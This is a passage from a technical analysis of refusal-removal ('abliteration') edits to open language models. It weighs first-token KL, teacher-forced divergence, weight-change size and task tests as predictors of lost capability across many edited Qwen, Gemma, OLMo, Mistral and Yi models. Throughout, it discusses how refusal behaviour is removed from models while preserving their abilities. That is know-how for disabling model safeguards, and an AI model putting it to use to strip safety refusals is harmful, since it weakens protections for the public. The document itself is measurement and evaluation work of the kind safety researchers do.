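The refusal counts are also unreliable. Heretic's evaluation searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and words such as "illegal", so it can count an answer that complies but adds a warning as a refusal. Young checked this method against a trained classifier on 900 answers from six edited models. Of the answers that the phrase search counted as refusals, the classifier labelled only about 11% as refusals. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the two that drive the correlation, the phrase search labelled half of the answers as refusals and the classifier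 labelled none. These answers came from separate prompts, and the classifier makes mistakes too, but part of the 0.87 correlation may reflect which models tend to add warnings.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't extend to capability. DeepSeek and Mistral each still refused 16 out of 100 prompts. Their KL values differed by a factor of seven, and the model with the lower KL lost more on GSM8K.

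### Whether mathematics overlaps with refusal

Based on the losses on GSM8K, Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that handle refusal. If so, removing refusal would necessarily remove some mathematical ability.

Some independent evidence supports a connection between reasoning and safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Yan and colleagues, who found neurons that serve both. Switching those neurons off made models less safe and worse at reasoning. Zhu and colleagues then looked for the connection in directions, which are closer than neurons to what abliteration removes. In Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, they calculated one direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions and another that separates refusal from compliance.

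The two directions overlapped only slightly. After a correction for patterns common to all the activations, their average cosine similarity was about 0.13 in absolute value. Cosine similarity is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 or −1 for directions along the same line. At 0.13, removing one direction would take away less than 2% of the other's squared length. An overlap this small doesn't make a 19-point loss look inevitable, though a small component can still matter if the model relies on it, and Yi may differ from Qwen.

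Young's own scores are harder to reconcile with a general overlap. Mistral had no measurable loss on GSM8K with any tool, and Yi had none with the two single-pass tools. The overlap theory could still explain Yi's scores if those two tools left more of its refusals in place, which the paper gives no figures to rule out. That wouldn't explain Mistral's result with Heretic, where the refusal count was the same as DeepSeek's and lower than Yi's.

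A simpler explanation is that written answers are easily disrupted, and GSM8K was the only one of the three tests that required them. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern after a change unrelated to refusal. The researchers removed eight attention layers, which carry information between tokens, from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model. Its MMLU score went from 62.1% to 62.0%, but its GSM8K score fell from 48.4% to 36.2%. Those scores alone might have suggested that the layers specialised in mathematics.

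He and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two kinds of test use the model. A multiple-choice question compares the probabilities of a few options once. In a written answer, the model chooses each token from the whole vocabulary and then continues from the text so far, including any wrong tokens. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that a multiple-choice test lists the correct answer among the options, so a damaged model may still select an answer that it can no longer produce.

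Errors can also build up over several steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) analyses the simplest case, in which every step has the same chance of success and no mistake is corrected. The chance of completing n steps is then the single-step accuracy raised to the power n. On a five-step problem, Yi's fall from 70.9% to 52.1% would require single-step accuracy to fall only from 93.4% to 87.8%. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration.

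Accumulated errors probably don't explain the whole GSM8K loss. Yi lost about 2.3% of its correct answers on MMLU. If its accuracy on each step of a GSM8K problem fell by the same proportion, it would take about 13 steps to produce the loss Young measured, but GSM8K problems are written to take between two and eight. The edit must have harmed Yi's written arithmetic more than its ability to choose a multiple-choice answer. The layer-removal results show a similar pattern outside mathematics. The altered Mistral model lost about a quarter of its GSM8K score and about a quarter of its score on short factual questions that it had to answer in its own words.

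Some of Yi's drop on GSM8K might come from answer formatting rather than weaker math. Young's 2025 paper used strict matching, which accepts a final answer only in the expected format. A model that solved a problem but stopped following the format of the worked examples would get no credit. His 2026 study used a more flexible rule, but the 2025 paper doesn't give Yi's score under one, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

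Yi's other scores make fragility a more likely explanation than a specific link between refusal and mathematics. Its losses on MMLU and HellaSwag were small, but each was more than 2.5 standard errors. Heretic's edit seems to have made the model slightly worse in general, and much worse at the one test that required it to write. Overlap between refusal and mathematics could still have contributed. A researcher could test this by removing an unrelated direction from Yi, with a weight change of the same size, and running the tests again. If the GSM8K score fell as far, the loss would have little to do with refusal. Adding multiple-choice mathematics and written questions on other subjects would show whether the edit had damaged arithmetic or writing.

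## Fifty-six edited models: divergence at the first token and over whole answers

Young's 2026 study has much of the data that his 2025 comparison lacked. It covers 56 edited models, each with a first-token KL value, a second divergence measure over whole answers, and scores on five tests. First-token KL had no visible relation to lost capability, while the whole-answer measure had a moderate one. Part of that difference comes from how Young selected the models, so the result is weaker evidence against first-token KL than it seems.

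### How the models were selected and tested

The edited models come from ten originals in the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each edit, Heretic tried 100 candidates. Young kept the candidate that left the fewest refusals among those whose first-token KL, averaged over 100 everyday harmless requests, was 0.1 or less. This produced 42 main edits. Of the other 14, ten came from repeat searches with a different random seed and four were made with a corrected version of one method.

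The five capability tests are GSM8K, IFEval, HumanEval, MMLU-Pro (a harder relative of MMLU) and MBPP (a set of short Python exercises). Young used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 problems from GSM8K and the full test sets of the other three. In the 2025 comparison, only GSM8K required a written answer. Here all five tests do, including MMLU-Pro, where the models write out their reasoning before choosing an option. If editing mainly harms writing, these tests are more likely to detect it than those in the 2025 comparison.

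Young summarises capability as the unweighted average of the five changes in score. HumanEval's 164 problems therefore count as much as MMLU-Pro's 1,000 questions, and one HumanEval problem moves the average by about 0.12 percentage points.

For the whole-answer measure, Young took 250 benign prompts from XSTest and 100 from JailbreakBench, two public collections for studying refusals. None of these prompts had been used in the search. XSTest's benign prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, sound dangerous but aren't. A model should answer all of them, but many refuse some.

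### From one token to a whole answer

Whole-answer KL is a sum over tokens because a model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. This result is called the chain rule. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use a version of it that can be written as

D(whole answer) = Σₜ E[ D( P(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

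Here y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every position t, including the one where the answer ends. E is the average over answers sampled from the original model. First-token KL is the t = 1 term of the sum.

If the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token, the total over a 400-token answer is 20 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.05 nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 16 percentage points, but at 20 nats the inequality sets no meaningful limit.

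An answer can diverge by a total of 20 nats without becoming worse. Most questions have a huge number of good answers that differ only in wording, and an edit that changes which phrases a model tends to use will make the original's exact wording much less likely. Two competent teachers explaining long division would probably diverge by far more than 20 nats. Whole-answer KL detects changes that first-token KL cannot, but most of the changes it detects may be harmless.

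The first token represents the rest of the answer better for some edits than for others. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) measured KL at each of the first 24 tokens after a different kind of weight edit, intended to make models resist instructions to lie. On all three models tested, the largest change was at the first token. In the Llama model, however, the divergence along false answers was 2.2 nats at the first token and still 1.9 nats at tokens 4 to 24, while along honest answers the edit changed little after the first token.

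Divergence follows another pattern after reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured a quantity related to KL throughout the solutions that two tuned models wrote to competition mathematics problems. On average, divergence was highest near the start, fell in the middle and rose a little at the end, but in individual solutions, high values were scattered throughout. If a refusal edit disturbs arithmetic in the same way, a measurement at the first token will miss most of the disturbance.

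### Teacher-forced divergence

Nobody can calculate whole-answer KL exactly for a large model, because it is an average over every answer the original model might write. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling answers from the original model, scoring each one with both models and averaging the difference in log-probability. Amini and colleagues show that this estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL never is.

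Their improved method keeps the sampled answers but computes the full KL over the vocabulary at each position, so the estimate can't be negative. They tried it on a small GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. Both methods gave an average of 6.76 nats, but with one sample per prompt the improved method reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

Young's teacher-forced divergence is simpler. The original model answers the 350 benign prompts, and both models then score the same text:

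divergence = (1/N) · Σ [ log P(token) − log Q(token) ]

The sum runs over all N tokens of the answers, and the unit is nats per token. "Teacher-forced" means that the edited model receives the original's tokens at every step instead of its own. At a value of 0.05, the edited model gives each token of the original's answers about 5% less probability, on average, than the original did.

The formula resembles the sampling estimate, but Young's answers are greedy, meaning that the original model always picked its most likely token. The chain rule requires answers sampled in proportion to their probability. Greedy answers leave out all the less likely tokens, and the average of log P − log Q over them is no longer an estimate of KL. The three invented two-token cases from the introduction to KL show how far apart the two quantities can be:

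| Original model | Edited model | KL, nats | Score on the greedy token, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | 0.040 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.118 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.999998, 0.000002 | 0.99 | −0.105 |

The greedy score is too high in the first two rows. In the last row it is negative, even though the true divergence is almost 1 nat, because the edited model has become more confident in the token that the original preferred. An edit that made a model overconfident could therefore look better than no edit. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale in Young's study, where all 42 main edits had a positive divergence.

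Greedy answers have advantages too. The five capability tests used them, so the measure is computed on the kind of answer the original model would be scored on. It requires only one probability per token from each model, which ordinary software can report, and anyone can repeat it without matching a random sample.

Teacher forcing has a weakness that sampling would not fix. The edited model always continues from the original's text, so its own mistakes never affect later predictions. If the edit makes one wrong step in a calculation more likely, the measure captures the lower probability of the right step but not the errors that would follow from the wrong one.

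Researchers who edit facts in language models faced the same problem earlier. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) describes the true KL between two models' answers as requiring too much computation for outputs longer than a few tokens. It instead computes the full KL over the vocabulary at each token of a reference answer and averages the results. *KLOD* (2026) also measures full-vocabulary KL along given answers. Neither method can produce a negative value like the one in the last row of the table, but both need the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position.

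The closest counterpart in abliteration is a measurement in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026). It uses teacher forcing over 50 tokens on 100 harmless prompts in a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, and keeps only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each position to save memory.

Fifty tokens are much better than one, but the answers in Young's study averaged roughly 280 to 410 tokens, depending on the original model. A 50-token window would cover the opening and perhaps the first step of a calculation. Keeping only 100 probabilities is usually harmless, since they generally contain nearly all of the total. But when an edit pushes a once-plausible token far down the list, KL becomes large, and the result depends on what the software substitutes for the missing probability.

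Petrov also doesn't say whether the reported values are averages per token or totals. A value of 0.005 adds up to 0.25 nats over the 50 tokens if it is an average, but comes to 0.0001 nats per token if it is a total. Petrov ran no capability tests, so the results can't show whether 50 tokens are enough to predict damage.

### The two correlations

Young compared both measures with the average change in test score across the 56 edited models. A negative correlation means that larger divergence went with larger drops in score.

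| Measure | Spearman correlation with capability change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First-token KL | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.24 |
| Teacher-forced divergence | −0.48 | −0.66 to −0.24 |

The correlation between first-token KL and capability is as close to zero as a study of this size is likely to find, although its interval includes a weak relation in either direction. Teacher-forced divergence does correlate with capability, but only moderately. Its correlation of −0.48 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the models' capability rankings unexplained.

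The two intervals barely overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of models. But the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because all 56 models derive from the same ten originals, and ten of the 56 repeat an edit already in the sample. These results are also secondary. Young designed the study to find out how easily refusals can be removed, and he did not preregister it.

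Two edits, one of Gemma-4-31B and one of OLMo-2-32B, lost far more capability than the rest, and both were within the KL limit. They belong to the group of four additional edits and might have produced the correlation by themselves. Young's published tables give the divergence and test scores of the 42 main edits, which do not include these two. Among those 42, the Spearman correlation is only slightly weaker, at −0.39.

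### Whether the contrast is fair to first-token KL

The two measures differ in much more than the number of tokens they cover:

| | First-token KL | Teacher-forced divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 everyday requests | 350 benign prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones |
| Positions | First token of the answer | Every token of the answer, up to 512 |
| Probabilities compared | Whole vocabulary | Only the token that the original model chose |
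| Role in the search | Minimised, and limited to 0.1 | None |
| Values in the 42 main edits | At most 0.1 | 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token |

The last two rows show the most serious problem for the comparison. The selection rule removed most of the variation in first-token KL, as the filter did for the thirteen models of Arditi and colleagues. This is called range restriction. For example, height is a poor guide to ability among professional basketball players, but only because short people rarely become professionals.

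Young's tables list the lowest refusal count that each search found with first-token KL limited to 0.05 and to 0.1. Where the looser limit gave a lower count, as it did for 34 of the 42 main edits, the selected edit must have had a KL between the two limits. First-token KL therefore varied by no more than a factor of two in most of the sample, while teacher-forced divergence varied by a factor of about 70.

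Suppose first-token KL had a correlation of −0.48 with capability change over a wide range of edits, and selection reduced the spread of KL to a quarter. By the standard formula for linear correlations, the expected correlation among the selected edits would be only about −0.14. That is well inside Young's interval, so his data can't rule out that first-token KL is as good a predictor as teacher-forced divergence when both are free to vary.

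Even so, first-token KL did not help in choosing between edits with values below 0.1, or among the models of Arditi and colleagues.

Noise in the test scores weakens both correlations. The standard error of a single score in Young's study was between 0.7 and 3.9 points, and he treats differences of one or two points as noise. For typical scores, the standard error of the five-test average is about 0.9 points. If the errors were independent, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The actual figure is somewhat lower because both models answered the same questions. The average changed by less than one point in 32 of the 42 main edits, so the measured changes in most of the sample may be noise.

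Edits of the same model also share noise, because Young subtracted the same original score from each edit's score. If the original had a lucky run on HumanEval, all of its edits will seem to have lost ability, which may strengthen or weaken the correlation, depending on how far those edits diverged.

Comparing edits of the same model avoids that problem. Young's tables contain four or five main edits of each original. Within these groups, the correlation between teacher-forced divergence and capability change was negative for seven of the ten originals and averaged about −0.2. The edit with the highest divergence also had the worst scores for only three originals, and guessing would have been right for two or three. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between models, some of which lost more than others under every edit. The groups are too small and the data too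 noisy to show that the measure fails within a model.

### Divergence caused by lost refusals

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, fell significantly on the 350 benign prompts in 41 of the 42 main edits. Teacher-forced divergence also counts this improvement as a loss, because the edited model gives a low probability to the original model's refusals.

As a hypothetical example of the size of this effect, suppose the original model refuses 35 of the 350 prompts in 100 tokens each, and all the answers together contain 120,000 tokens. If the edit reduces the probability of each refusal's first token from 99% to 1% but leaves the remaining tokens alone, the lost refusals add only about 0.001 nats per token to the average. The remaining tokens might be unaffected because a model that has been made to start with "I'm sorry, but" will often go on to refuse. If the edit instead makes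 tokens less likely throughout each refusal, with a divergence of 1 nat per token, the refusals add about 0.03 nats per token.

The median divergence of the 42 main edits was 0.033. Lost refusals could account for almost none or nearly all of a typical value, depending on how the edit acts. They are less likely to explain the highest values.

One edit is some evidence that lost refusals don't fully explain the divergence. It left Gemma-4-31B refusing about as much as before and is the only main edit that did not significantly reduce over-refusal, yet its divergence was 0.042 nats per token, slightly above the median.

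Counting lost refusals as divergence could weaken or strengthen its correlation with test scores. Lost refusals have nothing to do with programming or arithmetic, so including them should weaken it. But stronger edits may both remove more refusals and do more damage, in which case teacher-forced divergence might predict lost capability partly because it reflects the strength of the edit rather than the damage itself.

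Researchers could separate these explanations with little work. Young has released the refusal labels for every response, so they could recompute the divergence on only the prompts that the original model answered. Measuring first-token KL on the 350 benign prompts, and teacher-forced divergence on the 100 everyday requests, would show how much of the contrast is due to the prompts. Calculating both measures for the rejected candidates above 0.1, and testing a sample of those models, would address the restricted range.

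### What high and low values meant in practice

The figures below are calculated from Young's tables, with the 42 main edits sorted by teacher-forced divergence and divided into three groups of 14. This makes a particular divergence value easier to interpret than the correlation of −0.48 does.

| Teacher-forced divergence, nats per token | Edits | Average capability change | Range of capability change | Edits that lost more than 1 point |
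|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 to 0.020 | 14 | +0.1 pp | −0.9 to +0.9 pp | 0 |
| 0.021 to 0.048 | 14 | −0.6 pp | −2.8 to +0.5 pp | 4 |
| 0.049 to 0.279 | 14 | −1.1 pp | −4.2 to +0.4 pp | 6 |

None of the edits in the group with the lowest divergence lost as much as one point, but a higher divergence did not reliably mean a larger loss. An edit of Gemma-2-27B had a divergence of 0.161, the second highest of all, and its average score rose by 0.2 points, while an edit of another model with a divergence of 0.026 lost 2.8 points.

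These groups come from one study and contain 14 edits each, and their boundaries only divide the sample into thirds, so 0.020 shouldn't become another unexplained threshold. The value depends on the prompts, the length of the answers and how concentrated the original model's token probabilities were. Felicio's work on compressed models also suggests that such values don't transfer well between models.

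Public releases by other people provide more examples of high divergence without much loss. Young tested eight of them, made from five of his ten original models. Four refused less than his own best edit of the same model, and these four diverged by 0.085 to 0.151 nats per token, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for his edits. The values for his edits match those of Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, so the four releases must come from these models and not from Gemma or Mistral.

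The average test scores of the four releases stayed within one point of the originals. All four would belong to the highest group in the table, so treating a divergence of 0.1 as a sign of damage would have meant rejecting models that kept their abilities, at least on these five tests. The other four releases also stayed within a point on average, though scores on individual tests changed by more.

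### Divergence caused by software

A measured divergence can also come from the software that runs the models. Attention, the part of a model that draws on earlier text, can be computed in several ways that are mathematically equivalent but round their results differently. *EASE-KV* (2026), a study of models' memory, ran the same model on 20 questions with two implementations of attention. Three answers changed between right and wrong, in both directions, and the scores were 70% and 75%. The sample is tiny, but it shows that answers can change without any edit to the weights.

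The differences become larger if the implementations aren't equivalent. The Gemma 2 family is a design in which this could easily happen. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), its models limit the scores that determine how much attention each earlier token receives, by means of the formula

new score = 50 · tanh( old score / 50 )

A score of 10 barely changes, to 9.9, but a score of 50 falls to 38. Software that omits this limit will calculate different attention and therefore different probabilities. If an evaluator ran the original model with the limit and the edited model without it, their probabilities would diverge even if the weights were identical. The evaluator might then blame the edit and discard a sound model.

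How a model is stored can have a similar effect. The edited versions of Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model in Young's study, lack some of the original's components and store 48 others at lower numerical precision. Young notes that these differences alone change the probabilities, so the divergences for that model reflect both the edit and how the edited version was saved.

Such errors can affect both first-token KL and teacher-forced divergence, and neither number can identify the cause. A simple control is to save an unedited copy of the original model with the same software used for the edited versions, then measure its divergence from the original, which should be close to zero. *EASE-KV* uses a related check, processing identical text in different batches to measure how much the numbers vary on their own. A divergence from an edit means little unless it is clearly larger than that variation.

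## Which tests register the loss: coding, mathematics and long reasoning

First-token KL and teacher-forced divergence don't reliably predict lost capability, so an evaluator might prefer to run a few task tests before and after the edit. This works only if at least one test covers an ability the edit harmed. In Young's 2026 study, one edited model lost more than half its score on a programming test while its mathematics score hardly changed, so an evaluator who tested only mathematics would have missed the loss.

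### A loss concentrated in programming

The model, an edit of Gemma-4-31B, had a first-token KL of 0.061, well within the limit of 0.1. Its HumanEval score fell by 53.0 percentage points, from 152 of 164 problems solved to 65. It also lost 33.6 points on MBPP, 10.4 on IFEval and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro.

Young reports an average change of −21.4 points across all five tests, or −107.0 in total. The four losses above add up to −106.7, so GSM8K must have changed by about −0.3 points. Rounding in the published figures makes this estimate uncertain by up to half a point, or two or three of the 500 questions.

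Young's study includes four other edits of the same original model. The table lists all five in order of the first-token KL measured during the search.

| First-token KL, nats | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −8.4 | −2.8 |
| 0.061 | −9.7 | about −0.3 | −10.4 | −53.0 | −33.6 | −21.4 |
| 0.069 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
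| 0.085 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −4.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.093 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −2.2 | −1.2 |

All five edits lowered scores on both programming tests, and none changed the GSM8K score by more than about half a point. The two edits with the lowest KL divergence caused the largest losses on average.

An edit of OLMo-2-32B shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its KL was 0.085, and it lost 13.4 points on HumanEval, 19.2 on MBPP and an average of 8.1 across all five tests. Scores on the other three tests fell by about 2.6 points on average. Another edit of the same model lost 13.2 points on MBPP but only 0.2 on GSM8K and 0.3 on MMLU-Pro.

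The other two of Young's four additional edits had higher KL values, 0.097 and 0.099, but none of their test scores changed by more than 8 points.

A safety evaluator who used the damaged Gemma edit to judge how well the original model could write code for an attacker would have badly underestimated that ability, and could not have detected the problem from a mathematics score.

### Why the programming and mathematics scores diverged

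GSM8K may be too easy to reveal damage in a strong model like Gemma-4-31B, which solved 96.6% of the grade-school problems before the edit. Yi-1.5-9B, whose large GSM8K loss was the clearest sign of damage in Young's 2025 comparison, started from only 70.9%. But the original Gemma also solved 92.7% of HumanEval, and that score collapsed, so easy questions can't be the whole explanation.

The marking may also have contributed. A single missing bracket makes a program fail HumanEval or MBPP, whereas Young's flexible GSM8K marking can find the final number in a badly formatted answer. The edited model may still have been able to solve many of the programming problems but written its code in a form that the software could not extract or run. Young had to recompute scores after correcting a fault in the program that extracts code from MBPP answers.

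Young doesn't break down the failed programs by cause, but anyone with the saved answers could. If most contain sound code in the wrong format, a better prompt or extractor might recover much of the loss. If most run but return wrong results, the model has become worse at programming.

A general rise in careless mistakes is unlikely to explain the fall in HumanEval from 152 solved problems to 65. If a solution takes ten lines and every line has to be right, the edit would have to spoil about 8% of previously correct lines to cause that fall. The same error rate per step on five-step GSM8K problems would have reduced that score from 96.6% to about 63%. The damage must therefore have affected something that programming requires much more than simple arithmetic does. IFEval and MMLU-Pro also fell by about 10 points each, so the damage wasn't limited to code.

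### Reasoning models and longer solutions

The tests so far mostly require short answers, but reasoning models write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed a refusal direction from four such models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and compared performance on three hard tests: AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles).

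Across four models and three tests, the edited model did worse than the original in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically losing between 5% and 30% of its original score. These losses are relative, so a 20% loss would take a model from 50% to 40%. Arditi and different colleagues had earlier tested thirteen models that did not reason at length and found an average loss of under one percentage point outside TruthfulQA.

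The individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. If a model solves 12 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, a 5% relative loss is less than one problem and a 30% loss is three or four, which could easily be chance in a single run. Across the twelve comparisons, ten or more losses would occur only about 2% of the time if the edit had no effect and the comparisons were independent. Comparisons that share a model aren't fully independent, so the true figure is probably higher, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation.

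The study can't show whether reasoning models are more fragile than ordinary chat models or the harder tests are better at detecting damage, because both the models and the tests differ from those in Arditi's earlier work. Running GSM8K on the same edited reasoning models would help. If their GSM8K scores held up while their AIME scores fell, the choice of test would account for much of the difference.

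Errors that build up over a few steps in GSM8K have many more chances to do so in a long solution. If an edit adds a chance *e* of a fatal mistake at each of *n* steps, a fraction (1 − *e*)ⁿ of the previously correct solutions will remain correct:

| Added error rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.3% | 98.5% | 94.2% | 74.0% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |

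If an edit adds a 0.3% chance of error at each step, the model loses 1.5% of its correct five-step solutions, which a 500-question test would probably not detect. It loses 26% of its correct 100-step solutions, which is near the top of the range Yamaguchi and colleagues found. An edit could therefore leave GSM8K scores almost unchanged and still seriously harm long reasoning.

The calculation again leaves out self-correction, so it probably exaggerates the effect. But an edit could also make a reasoning model check its work less reliably, so that it misses errors the original model would have caught.

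A long chain of thought can also fail by never finishing. Yamaguchi and colleagues limited the length of each answer and measured the share of chains of thought still unfinished at the limit. With the type of edit they used in the capability tests, the share rose from 0.3–2.4% to 2.4–4.1%. With another refusal direction, it reached 39.9% in GPT-OSS-20B, where some of the text looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. They measured these rates on harmful requests, so the rates on mathematics and science questions may differ. If they are similar, unfinished answers explain only a small part of the larger losses.

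### Why some researchers test with full answers

Winninger (2026) argues in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* that cross-entropy is an inadequate check for reasoning models. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability a model gives to the tokens of an existing text, and perplexity is its exponential. Winninger therefore ran MMLU with full inference, in which each edited model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

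The paper states this reason in one sentence and doesn't test it, but a simple example supports it. In a 4,000-token solution, the edit might reduce the probability of one crucial token from 99% to 1%. The model would then almost always make a mistake at that point, but the average loss over the solution would rise by only about 0.001 nats per token, too little to notice. Teacher-forced divergence has the same weakness because it is also an average over the tokens of an existing answer.

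Full inference didn't always show a loss. Qwen3-8B kept its MMLU score after several increasingly large edits, whereas Qwen3-14B's score dropped, which Winninger could not explain. Yamaguchi's study ran three harder tests on Qwen3-8B and three other models, and scores fell in all but two of the twelve comparisons, so Qwen3-8B must have done worse on at least one test. The two papers edited the model differently, so this is only weak evidence that harder tests show damage that MMLU misses.

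### The random-direction control

A fall in test scores after a refusal edit, such as Yi's GSM8K loss, doesn't show that the lost ability depended on refusal. One way to check is to remove a random direction instead and run the same tests.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used this control to study a different ability. They forced models to begin their answers to harmful requests by agreeing to help, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A model with some insight into its own behaviour should disown these answers more often than its normal ones. In the original Qwen3-14B, the difference between the two rates was 74 percentage points.

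Removing the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters reduced the difference to nearly zero, but removing a random direction also reduced it in most cases. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction could account for the ability to recognise a forced answer but was not the only thing that ability depended on.

The same control, removing random directions, would help interpret Yamaguchi's results, which suggest that refusal and general ability are partly entangled in reasoning models. If it also reduced AIME and GPQA scores by 5% to 30%, the better explanation would be that long reasoning is easy to disrupt. The control could also show whether the edited Gemma model lost programming ability because of that specific edit or because the model is fragile.

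To make this control fair, an evaluator should scale the random edit until it changes the weights or activations as much as removing the refusal direction does. If a model's activations have 4,000 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,000 of their squared length. A refusal direction may account for far more, so removing it would be a larger change. It would also be better to try several random directions, since any one may be unusually harmful or harmless.

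### How many questions a test needs

Even the right test can miss damage if it has too few questions. The standard error of a score *p* on a test with *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving the error takes four times as many questions. The table assumes that the original model scores 70% and uses the question counts from Young's study: 164 for HumanEval, 500 each for GSM8K and MBPP, and 1,000 for MMLU-Pro.

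| Questions | Value of one question | Standard error of the score | Smallest significant drop, separate samples | Smallest significant drop, paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 0.61 pp | 3.6 pp | 9.9 pp | 4.8 pp |
| 500 | 0.20 pp | 2.0 pp | 5.7 pp | 2.8 pp |
| 1,000 | 0.10 pp | 1.4 pp | 4.0 pp | 2.0 pp |

"Significant" here means that chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. About half the time, a test will miss a real drop of exactly the size shown, because chance can make the measured drop smaller.

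The last column is much lower because both models answer the same questions, so a paired test can ignore the questions that both get right or both get wrong and count only the flips. If the edit had no real effect, a flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The exact McNemar test, which Young used, calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur in that case. The figures in the last column assume that 10% of the answers flipped.

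One edit of Qwen2.5-32B solved 139 HumanEval problems, compared with the original's 147. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of problems, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Because they were tested on the same problems, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many answers flipped, which the published scores don't show. If the edited model lost eight problems and gained none, the p-value would be 0.008, which is strong evidence of damage. Twenty losses and twelve gains would give the same net change but a p-value of 0.22, which is weak evidence. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of gains and losses, or the result for each question, alongside the scores.

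Running more tests also produces more false alarms. Young's 42 main edits and five tests make 210 comparisons. Even if no edit had any effect, up to about ten of these would be significant at the 5% level. When he tested the changes in the four additional edits, he used Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Whether a few tests are enough

MBPP was the most informative single test in Young's data. Among the 42 main edits, a test score fell by more than 4 points eight times, five times on MBPP, twice on HumanEval and once on MMLU-Pro. The five edits that lost more than 4 points on MBPP were also the only ones whose average over all five tests fell by more than 2 points.

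Part of that agreement is automatic, because MBPP counts towards the average. But these five edits also lowered scores on the other four tests by an average of 1.7 points, compared with about 0.15 for the remaining 37, so a large drop on MBPP was a sign of wider damage. Four of the five came from Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-2-32B, and the pattern may not hold for other models.

Relying on programming tests alone would still be risky. The fifth edit, made from an older Mistral model, lost 4.6 points on MBPP, 4.0 on GSM8K and 4.7 on MMLU-Pro, but only 1.8 on HumanEval. Yi's loss in the 2025 comparison was mainly in mathematics, although that study had no programming test. A reasonable minimum would be a programming test that runs the code, a mathematics test that the original model finds moderately difficult, and a test of long reasoning if the model is meant for it. The evaluator should look at the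 largest drop as well as the average, because with five tests a loss of 10 points on one of them lowers the average by only 2.

Such a set of tests could replace KL in deciding whether to use or release a finished edit. It is less practical during a search, because MBPP alone would require the model to write 500 programs for each candidate. A search could use KL to reject the worst candidates and then run the task tests on the few that remain. But a task score used to select candidates, like KL used that way, is no longer an independent check, so the selection should leave out at least one test of each important ability.

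## Size of the weight change and broken outputs in community-edited models

Test scores take hours to produce, and KL divergence requires running both models, but anyone with both sets of weights can measure how much they differ without running either model. If a larger change to the weights reliably meant more damage, measuring that change would be the check that needs the least compute. Two public comparisons help test this: Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* covers 23 altered versions of a small Google reasoning model with about 4.5 billion parameters, and Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* covers 12 versions of a larger one.

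Abliterlitics is an open-source toolkit for comparing edited models with their originals. Its author applied the same measurements of weights, first-token KL and test scores to popular and recent releases from Hugging Face. FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, has copies of the project's results for a third group, 12 versions of Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

Nobody has peer-reviewed these results, and most rest on a single run. Two of the Gemma 4 E4B releases happen to have identical weights, so any difference between their scores is noise. Their scores differed by six questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K and by 0.03 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, which suggests the measurements are repeatable, at least on the same equipment.

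### Relative edit size, tensor count and rank

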